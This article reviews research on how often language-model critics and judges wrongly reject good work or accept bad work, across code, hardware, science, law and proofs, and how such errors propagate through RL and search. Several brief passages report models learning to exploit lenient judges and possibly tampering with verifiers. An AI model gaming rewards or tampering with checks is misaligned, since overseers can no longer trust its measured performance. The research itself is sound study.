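# Errors in feedback written by language models, and whether training and search average them out

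## What model-written feedback is and where it enters training and search

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to produce more text, such as answers, essays and computer code. It can also evaluate such work. Given a question and an answer, it can list the answer's faults, judge it right or wrong, or score it out of ten. Developers use these evaluations as feedback. A model revises its draft using a list of faults, a training procedure strengthens behaviour that scored highly, and an automated search drops its low-scoring candidates and builds on the rest.

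People can supply this feedback too, but they are slow. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid programmers with a median of five years' experience to review short pieces of code, and the median review took about fifty minutes. A model is far faster, but it also makes mistakes, rejecting good work and approving bad work. A training run or a search may use many thousands of evaluations, and only some of the mistakes average out. Whether a mistake does depends on what kind it is and on what the surrounding procedure does with it.

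### Critiques, verdicts and scores

Model-written feedback comes in three forms. One is the critique, a written account of what is wrong with a piece of work or what to try next. A model that writes critiques is called a critic. OpenAI's critic quotes a passage of code and attaches a comment to it. In one example, the code was supposed to open files only inside a safe directory, so it checked whether the file's path began with that directory's name. The critic pointed out that an attacker could get past the check with a similarly named directory, and suggested a more reliable function. A critique usually contains several claims, each of which can be true or false. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but that longer critiques were also more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks.

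A verdict is a ruling, without explanation, that an answer is correct or incorrect, or that one of two answers is better. A score is a number, such as a mark out of ten or the share of test questions that a program gets right. A judge, or verifier, is anything that returns verdicts or scores. It may be a language model or an ordinary program that compares an answer with an answer key.

Models often give several of these forms of feedback together. In *RTLReviewBench*, a test of hardware code review, Mahmud (2026) had each model return a verdict, a confidence level and a short reason. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* that a critique adds the location of the weakness and a way to fix it. A score can rank two essays without explaining what the worse one lacks. But verdicts and scores have an advantage when the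 aim is to cancel errors, because verdicts can be put to a vote and scores can be averaged, while critiques have no obvious average.

### Two directions of error

A judge that accepts or rejects can go wrong in two ways.

| | The work is good | The work is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge accepts it** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **The judge rejects it** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

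In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), the judge answers yes or no to whether a program meets its written requirement. A "no" on a correct program is a false rejection, and a "yes" on a buggy program is a false acceptance.

The more common terms, "false positive" and "false negative", can have opposite meanings in different papers. In code review, a positive is usually a reported defect, so a false positive is good work judged bad. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts any comment on a clean pull request (a proposed change to a shared code base) as a false positive. In reinforcement learning, a positive is a reward, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response. Usage also varies within code review. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*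 (Jin and Chen, 2026) treats correct programs as the positive class, so a correct program that a model rejects is a false negative.

Critiques and scores fit the table less neatly. A critique can make either of the two errors, by objecting to a sound passage or by missing a broken one. It can also reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. Mahmud found models that correctly called a module buggy while citing a defect that did not exist. The wrong reason does little harm if only the verdict is used, but a lot if another model is about to edit the code based on it. A score can be off by a little or a lot, and the error does harm only once a threshold or a ranking turns the score into a decision. For example, a candidate that deserves 0.6 but gets 0.8 beats a better one correctly scored at 0.7.

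The number of errors counted in feedback depends on the standard used to define good work. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a model that reaches the right answer through faulty steps. A judge that accepts this work is correct if only the answer matters, but makes a false acceptance if the reasoning also had to be valid.

### The loops that use feedback

The simplest loop revises a single piece of work. A model writes a draft, a critic comments on it, and the model rewrites the draft with the comments in view, perhaps several times. An error in the critique affects the text only if the reviser acts on it. Kim and colleagues varied the critic and the reviser separately on a set of writing tasks. A larger critic wrote critiques that a judge model rated more highly, but the drafts improved little more on average. A larger reviser given the same critiques improved the drafts substantially more.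 Presumably the harm from a bad comment also depends on the reviser.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In the version that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model produces a group of answers to one question, the verifier gives each answer a reward *r* of 1 or 0, and the training procedure computes an "advantage" for each:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + *ε*)

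where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Take four answers, of which two are right. Correct rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.5, and both right answers gain. Now let the verifier reject one of them. The rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean falls to 0.25, and the rejected right answer receives exactly the same negative advantage as the two wrong ones. If the verifier rejects both right answers, all four rewards are equal and the question teaches the model nothing.

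Gupta and Joshi identify four ways such errors can enter. The reference answer may be wrong. The software that extracts the final answer from the response may misread it, or its settings may be too strict. The checker, test suite or judge may return the wrong verdict. Finally, the model may have enough access to its environment to tamper with the verifier.

Best-of-N sampling needs no training. A model produces N candidates, a judge scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. McAleese and colleagues used this method to choose critiques of code. For each piece of code, they ranked 28 sampled critiques by the score from a reward model (a model that predicts human ratings) plus a bonus for the number of passages the critique commented on, and kept the top one. Scoring errors affect the output by changing the ranking. A mistaken score affects only one output, but picking the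 maximum favours candidates whose scores are too high, a tendency known as the winner's curse.

Other loops improve something step by step: the instruction that steers a model, a computer program, or the scaffold of tools and memory around an AI agent. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, set out the common core. The search holds one incumbent, its best candidate so far. A proposer, usually a language model, writes *K* changed versions. The loop runs each of them on a selection set of *n* examples and computes its measured gain:

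measured gain = (1/*n*) × Σ (result of the new version − result of the incumbent)

with each result 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the best measured gain is above zero, that version becomes the incumbent.

Even when every example is graded perfectly, the scores in this loop contain error because the *n* examples are only a sample of the task. With 16 examples, one lucky success raises the score by more than six percentage points. If the incumbent won its place with a score inflated by luck, and the loop reuses the same examples, later candidates have to beat a score that is too high. Detecting the inflation requires a held-out score, computed on examples that the loop never used to choose anything.

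A population search keeps many candidates at once, varies them and selects among them, as evolutionary algorithms do. Some systems now search for better programs this way, using language models to write the variations. A scoring error can enter at every round of selection, and an overrated candidate may pass on its weaknesses to descendants before the error is detected. If a critic also advises the search on what to try next, its mistakes affect which candidates are created, before any scoring. Advice that repeatedly steers the search away from good candidates is a directional error. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) documents searches that ended up worse with a critic than without one.

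### Wrong critiques, better revisions

An early result made it seem that such errors might not matter much. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful outputs. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The model then critiqued its own answer under a written principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrote the answer based on the critique. They ran four rounds of this per prompt and trained another model on the revisions.

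In the samples they read from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, the critiques were sometimes reasonable but "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". The revisions were still generally more harmless than the original answers. The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, and any further improvement in later rounds was harder to see by reading.

Their appendix has an example in which the first answer gives tips on shoplifting. The first critique rightly objects that this is practical advice for committing a crime, and the revision advises against theft and mentions food banks. Two rounds later, the critique is that the answer should say theft is illegal, which it already does. In the fourth round, the critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though nobody has mentioned a child as the reader. The final revision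 no longer says that stealing is illegal.

It would be easy to read this as a case of errors cancelling out, but I think there are better explanations on offer.

In the same paper, Bai and colleagues also skipped the critique and just told the model to rewrite its answer. For small models, the critiques led to more harmless revisions. For large models, they made no noticeable difference, though the plotted scores were slightly higher with critiques throughout. So a large model could make most of the improvement from the bare request to remove harmful content, whatever the critique contained. This suggests that the earlier result was not a case of errors cancelling out. Kim and colleagues warn more generally that a capable model may improve its draft without following the feedback, so a better draft doesn't prove that the critique was useful.

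The set-up also made the critic's task easier. The prompts were meant to elicit harmful answers, so the first answers were typically bad, and a critic that condemned everything would usually have been right in the first round. A critic can wrongly reject a draft only once the draft is acceptable, which is when the shoplifting critiques go wrong. The gains were in harmlessness, as scored by a model trained on human preferences, and helpfulness scores fell as the revisions went on.

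### Random and systematic errors

Errors can cancel only if there are several evaluations and their errors differ. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in verifiers used for reinforcement learning. Errors are random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. They are systematic if that chance also depends on something else about the question or answer, such as a keyword or a format.

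Suppose two judges grade answers to hard mathematics problems. The first gives the right verdict 70% of the time on correct and incorrect answers alike, and its errors are independent each time it grades an answer. The second rejects every answer in a format it doesn't recognise, and 30% of the correct answers use that format. Both judges have a false-rejection rate of 30%. Taking the majority of five verdicts on each answer lowers the first judge's rate to about 16%, and taking the majority of 25 lowers it to about 2%. The second judge still rejects the same 30% of correct answers however many verdicts are combined, because it makes the same mistake every time.

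Repetition helps only if the coin is weighted toward the correct answer. Gupta and Joshi use a quantity called *J*, which equals 1 minus the false-acceptance rate minus the false-rejection rate. When errors are random, *J* is the gap between the average reward for good work and the average reward for bad work. The weighted coin has a *J* of 0.4, so repeated tosses can separate good answers from bad. A fair coin has a *J* of zero, and no number of tosses will separate them. When *J* is below zero, voting lowers accuracy. A judge that is right 40% of the time is right only about 32% of the time by a majority of five.

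For errors to average out, repeated verdicts also have to be independent of each other. A language model that always picks its most probable next word will tend to repeat its verdict, and adding randomness may not change much. When Mahmud sampled five verdicts per hardware module from three models, 93–94% of the modules got five identical verdicts.

Such format errors arise easily. A checker that compares strings may mark "0.5" wrong when the answer key has "1/2". Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced a format error by giving no reward to correct answers that contained a common piece of mathematical typesetting code. A model in training can learn to avoid a format that receives no reward. It can also learn to produce whatever makes a judge accept bad work, which makes systematic false acceptance an exploitable error.

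## How often critics reject good work

To measure false rejection, researchers need work they know is good. Most use computer code, because tests can check a program without relying on a reviewer's opinion. In their studies, critics rejected anywhere from about 2% to about 90% of correct programs. The rate depends heavily on the model and the wording of the request, but part of the range comes from programs that were counted as correct but contained bugs.

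### Correct hardware modules

RTLReviewBench, which Mahmud released in November 2026, has 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The two modules in a pair share a written specification, but one passes its tests in simulation and the other fails. Of the failing modules, 97 contain real mistakes made by language models, and engineers added faults to the other 17 by hand. The reviewer sees the specification and one module, and has to say whether the module is correct without running anything.

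Twelve models took the test. These are eight of them:

| Model | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |

All of the twelve models except Llama accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. False rejection rates ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. Together, the models made 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances on equal numbers of correct and buggy modules.

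Catching many bugs is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is good, since a reviewer that rejected everything would catch every bug. GPT-4.1 caught slightly more bugs than Claude Haiku 5.5, but it also rejected more than half of the correct modules. The models that answered briefly reported near-certainty even though between a sixth and a third of their verdicts were wrong, so their stated confidence was no help. Gemma reported full confidence on 224 of 228 modules. The stated confidence of models that reasoned at length matched their accuracy much better.

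Mahmud read the false rejections and found three recurring causes, one of which was misapplied Verilog rules. For example, one correct module shifts a four-bit number left and stores the result in an eight-bit wire. Verilog does this calculation at the width of the destination, so no bits are lost. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected the module with 98% confidence, on the grounds that the shift would cut the result off at four bits.

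Another cause is an invented requirement, such as a particular delay or style of reset that the specification doesn't mention. Models also objected to legal constructs, such as those from SystemVerilog, the newer version of Verilog. Of GPT-4.1 mini's 61 false rejections, 27 came from technical points such as bit widths and state encoding, 22 from timing and reset conventions, and nine from objections to dialect and similar matters. In the remaining three, the model's explanation contradicted its verdict.

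These errors are mostly systematic. A model that gets the width rule wrong will probably reject the next module that relies on that rule. Majority voting over repeated samples from one model did not help.

### Right verdicts for invented reasons

A model that rejects most modules will correctly reject many buggy ones without finding the bug. To see how often this happened, Mahmud audited the explanations behind all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts. Two judge models from different companies received the specification, both modules and the failing test output, but not the reviewer's name. They classified each explanation as naming the real defect, naming a nonexistent one, or being too vague to tell. A third model settled disagreements, and a human checked every explanation the judges called false.

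About 94% of the explanations identified the real defect. The judges marked 50 as false, and the human check confirmed 48 of them. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module whose reset worked incorrectly, but both cited a legal SystemVerilog construct and neither mentioned the reset. Llama did worst. It flagged 84 of the 114 buggy modules, but only 47 of its explanations identified the bug.

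The 94% overstates how reliable an objection is, because the audit covered only correct detections. When a model rejects a correct module, there is usually no real defect to name. GPT-4.1 rejected 179 modules, of which 67 were correct and 112 were buggy. It cited a false defect for nine of the buggy ones, so roughly 42% of its objections were unfounded, on a test set where half of the modules were buggy.

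### Reasoning before the verdict

Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict first and a short reason afterwards. In 15 responses, the model gave a verdict and then argued for the opposite one. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, had already recorded a verdict of "buggy" for a correct module when it wrote that its initial assessment was wrong.

Mahmud then changed the prompt so that the model had to trace the circuit's signals and timing step by step and give its reason before its verdict. The false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3% for GPT-4.1, from 53.5% to 18.4% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 38.6% to 15.8% for Gemma. All 15 contradictions ended in the right verdict.

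A further test on these three models separated the effects of the two changes. Asking for the reason before the verdict, without asking for a trace, raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average. Asking for a trace but leaving the verdict first lowered accuracy by about 1 point, although the answers became much longer. Both changes together raised it by about 13 points, so tracing helped only when the model did it before giving its verdict.

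A reviewer can make fewer false rejections just by being more lenient, and false acceptance did rise for some models, from 1.8% to 8.8% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.6% to 14.0% for GPT-4.1 mini. The quantity *J*, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, helps to tell leniency from better judgement. For GPT-4.1, *J* rose from 0.39 to 0.72, so the model became much better at telling good modules from bad. Llama's false rejection fell from 41.2% to 28.9%, but its false acceptance rose from 26.3% to 36.0% and its *J* rose only from 0.33 to 0.35, so the change was almost all leniency. Models that already reasoned at length before answering changed little.

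### When reviewers must also explain and repair

Jin and Chen found what looks like the opposite effect. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct and buggy versions of short Python programs from three public collections. One prompt asked only whether the program met its written requirement. Another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest prompt asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

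On the 164 HumanEval programming tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 43 correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 120 under the fullest prompt, while its false acceptances fell from four to zero. The effect was smaller for other models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's false rejection rate rose from 25.6% to 34.1% on the same tasks. For Gemini and Mistral Small, asking for an explanation without a repair slightly lowered false rejection.

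The order of the output helps reconcile the two results. All of Jin and Chen's prompts put the verdict first, so the explanation could not inform it, just as in Mahmud's test of tracing after the verdict. That explains why the extra text didn't help, but not why it did harm. Jin and Chen attribute the harm to models becoming more conservative when asked for explanations and repairs. One plausible mechanism is that an instruction to fix a program suggests that something in it is broken.

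They also sorted the reasons that models gave for 4,190 rejections of programs labelled correct. In nearly half (48.2%), the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14.1% it added a requirement that the task did not contain, in 13.2% it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to", and in 11.7% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Invented requirements turn up in both studies. But a vague claim of faulty logic can be true, and some of these programs did have faulty logic despite being labelled correct.

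### Faulty answer keys

In November 2026, Farrag repeated the experiment on six newer models from six companies, using the same programs and prompts. The original false-rejection rate under the fullest prompt, averaged over models and collections, was 60.7%. Farrag's was 20.3% with the original scoring method, and it fell further as the labels improved.

| Reviewers and labels | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
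|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, labels checked against stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, disputed labels settled case by case | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The drop from the first row to the second probably owes a lot to better models, but the sampling settings and system prompt changed too, and Farrag could not separate their effects. Model strength does seem to matter. With the stronger-test labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs under the fullest prompt, against 18.6% for its smaller sibling Claude Haiku 5.5. (The third row also adds Java versions of some tasks and reads the verdicts more strictly.)

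The rest of the decline comes mainly from errors in the answer key. One of the three collections, Mostly Basic Programming Problems, came with tests for every task, but the released checking code defined those tests without running them, so any program that loaded passed. When Farrag ran the tests, 26 of the 533 entries labelled correct failed. Those 533 entries contained only 91 different programs, so one bad label could count against a reviewer many times. Eight faulty programs accounted for 46 of the entries.

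Stronger tests still missed many defective programs. Farrag checked every "correct" program that at least one reviewer had rejected under the fullest prompt, looking for a valid input that produced a wrong answer. This search and other checks found defects in 79 of the 424 programs still labelled correct. One task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the official solution returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The original scoring counts a model's correct rejection of this program as an error.

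Even a small share of faulty programs can inflate a false-rejection rate a lot, because a competent reviewer rejects them more often than sound ones. If a share *d* of the programs labelled correct is faulty, then

measured false rejection = (1 − *d*) × (rejection rate on sound programs) + *d* × (rejection rate on faulty programs)

Suppose a fifth of the programs that an answer key marks correct are faulty, and a reviewer rejects 60% of those and 6% of the sound ones. The measured false-rejection rate is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 60% = 16.8%, nearly three times the true rate. These round numbers roughly match Farrag's data. With such a key, a reviewer's measured rate can also rise because it gets better at finding bugs. The check of rejected programs newly exposed 39 defective ones, and in 29 of them a reviewer that rejected the program had named the actual defect.

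The 5.9% may be too low. Farrag searched for faults mainly among rejected programs, so faulty programs that every reviewer accepted may still count as correct and lower the rate. The rate also depends on how strict the requirement is. If programs that fail only at the limits of the computer's number formats count as correct, the rates become 5.0% for a verdict alone and 8.7% for the fullest prompt. I trust the direction of the correction more than the exact figure.

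The fullest prompt still increased false rejections. It multiplied them by 1.45 in the original study and by 1.37 with Farrag's models under the same scoring. But a similar proportional increase now adds only 2.2 percentage points with the settled labels, compared with 18.8 in the original study.

Hardware labels had similar problems, which Mahmud tried to remove before scoring. Six modules labelled buggy had failed their tests only because of simulator quirks, and would have accounted for half of all apparent false acceptances if they had been kept. One faulty pair seems to have remained. All twelve models rejected a module labelled correct, but the official solution contradicted a table in its own specification.

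### Nitpicks and invented bugs in written critiques

A written critique can mix right and wrong objections, so measuring its errors takes a different method from measuring those of a single verdict. McAleese and colleagues developed one in 2024 for CriticGPT, a critic they trained. Paid programmers compared four critiques of the same code at a time, without knowing which came from a person and which from a model. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. For code with a known bug, they also saw a description of it, which made their ratings more consistent.

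Models nitpicked and invented bugs much more often than human reviewers. CriticGPT did so less than the ordinary ChatGPT of the time, and people who edited CriticGPT's drafts did so less than CriticGPT alone but more than people working without it. McAleese and colleagues still called CriticGPT's absolute rate "quite high". However, the ratings only compare critics with each other, so they don't measure what share of objections were false. Almost all of the code in the main comparisons contained a known bug, so they also don't measure how often the critic would object to correct code.

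The trade-off between long and short critiques also held between models. Those that invented more bugs caught more real ones. CriticGPT's developers could adjust this trade-off without retraining the model. When they picked the best of the sampled critiques, they could change the bonus for each passage a critique commented on. A larger bonus gave more complete critiques with more spurious claims. Nobody knew which setting was best for training a model on the results, because testing each one would have required a separate, expensive training run.

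### Papers, proofs and legal answers

Unlike short programs, almost all scientific papers have flaws that a reviewer can fairly criticize, so researchers usually measure the share of criticisms that are false.

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own human reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists judged 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, 83.7% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 81.9% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's, compared with 92.3% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer and 79.1% for its lowest-rated. All three models therefore fell between the best and worst human reviewers, with 14% to 18% of their criticisms judged wrong or unclear.

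Most of the models' wrong criticisms came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of material in long papers and their supplements, or exaggerating minor issues. The first problem resembles the misapplied Verilog rules. But the models' correct criticisms were, on average, more significant than those of the best human reviewer. Correctness is also less certain here than for code, since two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time.

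In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They inserted errors into some copies and left others unaltered, then checked the objections to the unaltered copies using model judges, computer algebra and executed code. For most systems, fewer than 10% of these objections were judged clearly false. Three models that worked from a long, structured list of instructions had higher rates on the machine-learning papers, from 11.5% to 22.7%.

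The subject of the objection made a much larger difference. The leading systems' mathematical objections were false 30% of the time on the astrophysics papers and 67% of the time on the machine-learning papers. Of their general objections, such as an inconsistency between the methods and the results, 3% were false. An objection to an equation is precise enough to be plainly wrong, while a general complaint about a long paper usually has some basis.

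On the machine-learning papers, the structured instructions cut GPT-5.5's false objections from 12 to 9. But its total objections fell from 131 to 69, because it made fewer of the safe, general ones, so the share of objections that were false rose from 9% to 13%.

Proofs and legal answers can also be judged right or wrong, but by human graders instead of tests. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model marked legal answers against an official answer, and people marked the same ones. The model wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. People considered 72% of the answers correct, so the model rejected 15% of the good answers and accepted about 3% of the bad ones. Its errors leaned toward false rejection, much as in hardware review. In a typical false rejection, the answer agreed with the facts but left out detail, which the human raters allowed.

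The imbalance was milder for proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compares a human grader with a strict rule that passes a proof only if all three automated judgements pass it. Across 1,000 cases, the rule wrongly rejected 76 and wrongly accepted 45 by the human's standard. When GPT-5.5 reviewed 15 of the false rejections without knowing which verdict was whose, it agreed with the automated judges on eight. Another model's opinion can't show that the human was wrong, but some disputes were about whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it, and competent graders can differ on that.

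A judge can also reject good work because it wrongly assumes the question is correct. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of judges on university-level proofs, includes a task to prove an "if and only if" statement that is false in one direction. Strong solver models noticed this and gave a counterexample, but the judges marked them down for not proving the statement. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview took off a tenth of the marks even though it called the solver's insight "superior to the flawed problem statement".

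### How many objections are right

The chance that an objection is right depends on both the critic's error rates and how much of the work it reviews is bad.

Take a reviewer with GPT-5.4's rates from the hardware test, 28.9% false rejection and 3.5% false acceptance, and give it 100 submissions of which 10 are buggy. It catches 9.65 of the 10 on average. It also rejects 28.9% of the 90 correct ones, which makes about 26 false alarms. That is roughly 36 objections, of which only about 27% are right, from a reviewer that finds nearly every bug. In general, if a share *p* of the work is bad,

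share of objections that are right = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*r*]

where *a* is the false-acceptance rate and *r* the false-rejection rate. The next table applies this to GPT-5.4 and to Claude Haiku 5.5, the best reviewer in the hardware test.

| Share of work that is bad | GPT-5.4's objections that are right | Claude Haiku 5.5's objections that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | over 99% |
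| 50% | 77% | 98% |
| 10% | 27% | 86% |
| 1% | 3% | 35% |

Test sets usually contain equal numbers of good and bad items, which makes objections look more trustworthy than they would be on mostly good work. Even at the low rates from Farrag's settled labels, if 10 programs in 100 were buggy, about 35% of the objections under the explain-and-fix prompt would concern correct code. With the labels from the stronger tests, the estimate would have been 59%, so the quality of the labels determines whether most objections appear right or wrong.

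McAleese and colleagues applied CriticGPT to ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic claimed a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique together. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. The critic was still useful, because second raters without a critique lowered the rating of such answers that much only 6% of the time. Some of the problems claimed in the other 76% of cases may have been real but minor.

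The same arithmetic applies in a revision loop. As a draft improves, fewer real faults remain, so a larger share of the critic's objections are false even though the critic hasn't changed. The later shoplifting critiques in *Constitutional AI* are an example.

If 90 of 100 candidates in a search are bad, about 97% of GPT-5.4's objections would be right. Its advice would therefore look excellent, but it would still reject about three of the ten good candidates.

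## When judges accept bad work

Unlike code reviewers, which err mostly by rejecting good programs, many judges of other work err mostly by accepting bad work. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. One of the checkers was a program that compares the final answer with an answer key by fixed rules. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, it rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. A language model judging answers to the same problems rejected 16.2% of the correct ones and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

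Not every learned judge tends to accept bad work. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports error rates for two reward models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. One of them, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted almost no wrong answers but rejected two in five correct ones.

| Checker | Problems | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0.0% | 0.90 |
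| Language model judge | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | GSM8K | 32.4% | 21.6% | 0.46 |

The 2.0% may be too low for answers that models write themselves. The researchers made wrong answers by altering numbers in correct ones, and a solution with one altered number often contradicts itself. A reward model's balance between false acceptances and false rejections also depends partly on the score its user requires for an answer to pass. Raising that threshold reduces false acceptances but adds false rejections.

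### Programs that check answers and code

Rule-based checkers reject correct answers because they recognise only the forms that their programmers foresaw. For example, a checker may fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on answers to problems from four mathematical training sets. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of the correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest set. On general science questions, where answers vary more in form, one of the checkers rejected over half of the correct answers.

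Whether a checker accepts a correct answer depends heavily on the details of its software. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one checker's failures. It could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of the rewrites. Real models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages are not error rates in ordinary use.

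Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. One of Xin's checkers allows a numerical answer to differ from the reference by one part in 10,000, presumably to allow for rounding, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. In the tests, it rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers.

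Tests for computer code err mostly by accepting wrong programs, since they try only some of the inputs a program might receive. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for Mostly Basic Programming Problems accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of those programs were wrong on inspection. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses that these errors persist for a given task, so rerunning the test doesn't help.

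Whether tests mostly accept bad work or reject good work can depend on who or what writes them. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, an automated attacker looked for wrong repairs that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and found one for 28.5% of sampled tasks. When language models wrote tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

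Formal proof checkers can also accept bad work, but in a narrower range of cases. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, verifies that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean's own language. If someone translated the original problem into that language incorrectly, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### Judges with a rubric

Many questions in medicine and science have no single final answer to check against a key. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response, and have a model check whether the response meets each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested several models as rubric judges on a small model's responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared the judges' verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger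 models, each of which agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly denied | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

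All four judges gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit. But these percentages are shares of all the criteria, while the rates for MATH-500 are shares of the wrong answers or of the correct ones. A judge can therefore look lenient here just because the responses failed more criteria than they met. If the responses failed 60% of the medical criteria, for example, GPT-4o-mini would have wrongly credited about 17% of the failed criteria and wrongly denied about 17% of the met ones, making it neither lenient nor strict. Qwen3-30B-A3B was almost certainly lenient in medicine, because its two rates would be equal only if the responses had failed about 97% of the criteria.

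Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at why judges gave undeserved credit. They collected 53,447 cases from training runs and had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each. In 36.0% of the cases, the judge gave credit when the response met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug without stating the required dose. In 34.6%, it credited something the response had left unstated, such as a dose that a doctor could guess. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a loose match, such as general remarks about dosing instead of the required dose.

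A weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as a strong one, but in almost the same proportions. The errors are systematic because they depend on how the criterion and the response are worded, so a second verdict from the same judge would probably repeat many of them. Some model judges even approve answers with no content, and a model trained against such a judge can learn to exploit this.

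### Models judging their own work

Developers often use one model both to produce work and to judge it. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports an early test of this practice. GPT-4 wrote plans for rearranging stacks of blocks and then judged them. If it rejected a plan, it explained why and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. A conventional plan checker then examined the final plan for each of 100 problems. GPT-4 had approved 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

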